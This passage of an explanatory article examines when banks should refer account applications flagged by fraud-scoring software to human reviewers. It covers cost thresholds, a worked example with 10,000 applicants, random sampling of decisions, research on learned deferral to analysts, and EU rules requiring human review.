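The same analyst may catch some types of fraud more often than others, and so belong in different rows for different frauds. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes that analysts catch 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams that manipulate the victim into paying. A stolen account leaves traces, such as an unfamiliar phone, whereas the victim of a scam authorises the payment herself. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but if the pattern is right, a bank should refer suspected takeovers to analysts over a wider range of fraud probabilities than suspected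 scams.

Reviews can also be too expensive to use at all. The range disappears once *c* reaches

*AR* / (*A* + *R*) × (1 − *m* − *f*)

That is about €31 for the reviewer who misses 30% of impostors and €17 for the one who misses 60%. If *m* and *f* add to 1, the reviewer accepts impostors and genuine customers equally often, so the review has no value even if it is free.

The rule works only if *p* is an accurate probability. Of 1,000 applicants whom the software rates at 5%, about 50 should turn out to be impostors, and a bank has to check this before it relies on the limits. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's miss rate is fixed, but people miss a larger share of impostors when impostors are rare. Reviewers therefore probably do worse near the bottom of the range than the formula assumes, so the lower limit should be somewhat higher.

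The choice of *R* matters more than either of these. A figure of €50 might cover the profit the bank loses when it turns Ruth away, but not her trouble in finding another account. If the bank also counted her loss and set *R* at €500, it would refer applicants between 3.9% and 61%. It would review many people it now refuses automatically. It would also accept more people without review, because reviewers sometimes refuse genuine customers.

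### A day with 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply in one day and 100 of them are impostors. The software sorts them as follows.

| Software's result | Genuine customers | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 8,415 | 10 |
| Refer | 1,386 | 50 |
| Reject | 99 | 40 |

The reviewers miss 15 of the 50 impostors they see, so 25 impostors get accounts, including the ten that the software accepted. The reviewers also refuse about 69 of the 1,386 genuine customers, which brings the total refused to about 168. At four minutes a case, the 1,436 reviews take about 96 hours, a day's work for 12 people.

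The next table compares this with three other ways to handle the same applicants, at the same costs and error rates.

| Arrangement | Impostors admitted | Genuine customers refused | Review time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software accepts the doubtful cases | 60 | 99 | None | €64,950 |
| Software refuses the doubtful cases | 10 | 1,485 | None | €84,250 |
| Reviewers decide the doubtful cases | 25 | 168 | 96 hours | €37,700 |
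| Reviewers decide every case | 30 | 495 | 667 hours | €84,750 |

The first two rows slightly understate how well the software could do. It could instead split the doubtful cases at the probability where accepting and refusing cost the same, which is *R* / (*A* + *R*), or 4.8%. Review would then save less than the table shows.

Reviewing everyone, as in the bottom row, takes seven times as long as reviewing only the doubtful cases, yet it lets in more impostors and turns away more genuine customers. The software is very accurate when its scores are very high or very low, and reviewers who ignore its results make mistakes in those cases that the software would avoid.

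*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a formula for this comparison that combines the reviews that automation saves, the fraud that software approves but reviewers would have caught, the fraud that software blocks but reviewers would have missed, and the genuine business that software blocks. With the figures above, the formula puts the advantage of referral over reviewing everyone at about €25,700 a day, whereas the table gives about €47,000. The formula's result is lower because it leaves out reviewers' false rejections, which here are 426 genuine customers whose cases the software decides by itself and whom reviewers would refuse. A bank that used the formula unchanged would therefore overvalue human review.

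### Impostors who never reach a reviewer

Even perfect reviewers would not catch the ten impostors the software accepts each day, because it never refers those cases to them. The bank could lower the limit for referral, but some of the ten may have scores as good as any genuine customer's.

The bank can find wrongly accepted applicants by reviewing a random sample of those it accepted. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating card-fraud investigations, real alert systems routinely send some randomly chosen transactions to analysts, whatever their risk score. These checks take time, so *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* rightly counts them as human reviews when it calculates the workload.

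Checking a random sample of accepted applicants helps the bank estimate how many impostors its software admits, but catches few of them. If the bank checks 400 of the 8,425 applicants accepted each day, its reviewers work 27 more hours a day and catch, on average, one impostor every three days. Over 30 days, they check 12,000 people and catch about ten impostors. Knowing that reviewers miss 30% of impostors, the bank can estimate that the sample contained about 14, and that its software therefore admits about ten a day.

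However, the same reviewers would also flag about 600 genuine customers during the month, so only about one flagged person in 60 would be an impostor. The bank therefore needs a slower second check on everyone the reviewers flag in the sample, such as a phone call or a review of a few weeks of account activity, before it closes any accounts or counts anyone as a fraudster.

The sample also gives the bank better data for improving its software. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the selective labels problem, in which the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it would replace. If a bank trains its model only on cases its reviewers examined, the model learns to recognize impostors who look suspicious but little about convincing ones.

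Refusals need sampling too, and in this example the bank could examine all 139 in about nine hours. Under the cost rule, it shouldn't let the reviewers reverse refusals, because they would accept 94 genuine customers, worth €4,700 to the bank, and 12 impostors, who would cost it €12,000. But it could use their findings to select people for a more thorough check. If each wrongly refused customer cost the bank €500, it would be worthwhile to let reviewers reverse refusals even after the ordinary four-minute review.

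### Software that learns when to refer

The formula uses one miss rate for every reviewer and every case, but one analyst may be good at spotting invented employers and another at noticing stolen identities. Researchers have tried to use these differences through *learning to defer*, in which software estimates how likely it and each reviewer are to be right about a case, then uses those estimates to choose who decides. The older approach, rejection learning, uses only the software's uncertainty.

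*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) tested both on applications for bank accounts. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They used a million artificial applications modelled on real ones and, lacking a large public record of analysts' decisions, simulated 50 analysts. Some relied heavily on the model's score, some considered few facts, and some were especially likely to wrongly refuse older customers. Each could handle only a limited number of cases.

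The software refused the 5% of applicants with the highest risk scores, sent the next highest to analysts and accepted the rest. The researchers expressed all errors as an equivalent number of missed frauds, which came to 918 for the model alone. Human review reduced this total, but learned assignment of cases to analysts was less effective than random assignment. Random assignment brought the total down to between 746 and 768, depending on the staffing, and learned assignment to between 765 and 790. The researchers suspect that the analysts' histories contained too few frauds for the software to learn who was good at finding them. One learned method did perform best when every analyst on the team had a simpler pattern of mistakes.

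Allowing more cases to go to reviewers also made little difference. In otherwise identical tests, raising the maximum share of referrals from 20% to 50% lowered the cost from 753 to 746, a drop within the normal variation between runs.

Learned assignment did better in a later test, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), in which software divided fraud alerts among nine simulated analysts and a model. The software learned from past alerts that had each been reviewed by only one analyst, as in a real bank, and assigned each batch as a whole so that nobody exceeded their workload limit. In one scenario, the harm from errors was equivalent to 4.0 missed frauds per 100 alerts with random assignment and 3.4 with the new method. The new method significantly outperformed an existing learned method in five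 of six scenarios. In the sixth, where false rejections carried the least weight and the software raised fewer alerts, it did no better than random assignment.

The weakness of both tests is that a formula generated the analysts' mistakes from the facts of each case, so the software was looking for patterns that the researchers had put there. Tom's mistakes may depend on something outside the case, such as how tired he is. A newer version of the work, *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, reports that its invented analysts resemble real ones in how consistent they are and how often they agree. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that software could predict a real analyst's errors. The paper also reports that the ranking of methods varied greatly with the analysts available, so a bank can't assume that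 the best method in a published test will suit its own staff.

Existing methods for dividing cases between software and experts get worse as the number of experts grows and tend to overlook rare specialists, according to Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. A bank's only expert on forged payslips might therefore be sent few of those cases.

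Learned referral can also fail when the cases change, and fraudsters have good reason to change them. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five that refer a case whenever the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They tested the methods on detecting glaucoma in photographs of eyes. Several of the threshold methods chose better cases to refer, and the learned methods performed worst when the researchers blurred the photographs or added noise. One learned method referred mainly diseased eyes, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly.

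Fraud researchers have run into the same problem as those working with eye photographs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues propose software that switches to a different referral policy when its estimates become uncertain, and report that this beat existing methods in fraud detection. For now, a bank would be sensible to start with the two cut-offs and random assignment, and adopt learned referral only if it does better on the bank's own recent cases.

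### Five ways to improve the reviews

Much of the evidence on how to improve reviews comes from face matching. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) still lists as future work a controlled study of fraud reviewers who use AI-written case summaries.

A bank can have its reviewers judge each case before they see the software's score. If they can change their answers afterwards, as many of Hua and colleagues' volunteers did, the bank has to use the first answer, for instance by sending the case to someone else when that answer disagrees with the software. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, suggests a more limited use, in which reviewers decide a few cases before the software does and the firm compares the results to see whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgment.

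A lender could test how seeing the software's answer affects reviewers of its own loan files by copying the design of *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). In that study, 167 security analysts sorted suspicious emails. One group saw an AI system's verdicts, with the emails in an order based on them. Another had the same order but no verdicts, and a control group had a random order. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of seeing the verdicts from the effect of the order.

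The bank needs to know *m* and *f* to set its limits, and planted test cases are the best way to measure them, though planting cases doesn't in itself make reviewers better. The bank needs a fairly large number of these cases. If reviewers miss 15 of 50 planted impostors, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, which puts the upper limit for referral between 9% and 19%.

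A second reviewer can catch impostors the first one missed. On the invented day, a second reviewer could check the 1,332 referred applicants whom the first accepted, 15 of whom are impostors. If the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, the second catches ten or eleven of the impostors but also refuses 66 more genuine customers. The extra check takes 89 hours and saves about €3,200 after all costs. However, the first reviewer's decision can sway the second, just as the software's can. If knowing of the first approval meant the second reviewer caught only seven impostors, the check would cost slightly more than it saved. Second reviewers should therefore not see the first decision.

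The Chinese lender's records and the face-matching experiment with time pressure provide some support for limiting reviewers' workload. A limit on cases per hour looks more promising than extra breaks, since compulsory rests didn't help face matchers.

If the bank has only 48 hours of reviewers' time instead of 96, it should refer fewer cases, choosing those where a review saves most, rather than give each case two minutes. A review saves €28 on average at a fraud probability of 4.8%, but about €1.50 at 1% and about €2.80 at 12%. A queue that handles cases in order of arrival, like the one in *PixSim*, doesn't account for these differences.

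Telling reviewers how their cases turned out costs little and is popular with them, but there is little evidence that it improves their decisions, apart from modest gains in face matching. In lending, this feedback also arrives late and leaves out the applicants they refused. Planting test cases among the real ones avoids both problems, because the bank already knows the right answers and can give feedback the same day.

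Alves and colleagues warn that if software sends the hardest cases to the best reviewer, that reviewer's record will look worse. They suggest regularly assigning every reviewer some cases at random and judging them on those.

### When the law requires a person in every case

The cost rule doesn't take the law into account. On the strict reading of Article 76(5) of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, from July 2027 a bank could not leave the 8,425 easy acceptances to software, however well the software handled them. Having reviewers check a random sample wouldn't be enough, just as spot checks don't satisfy the ICO.

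A bank in this position has to pay for the 667 hours, but it can avoid much of the harm shown in the bottom row of the table. Most of that harm falls on the 421 genuine customers whom the software would have accepted but a reviewer refuses. The bank could have a second reviewer check any refusal of an applicant the software rates as safe. If the second reviewer decides independently and that decision is final, the bank accepts about 400 of the 421, along with two more impostors, for 29 extra hours of work.
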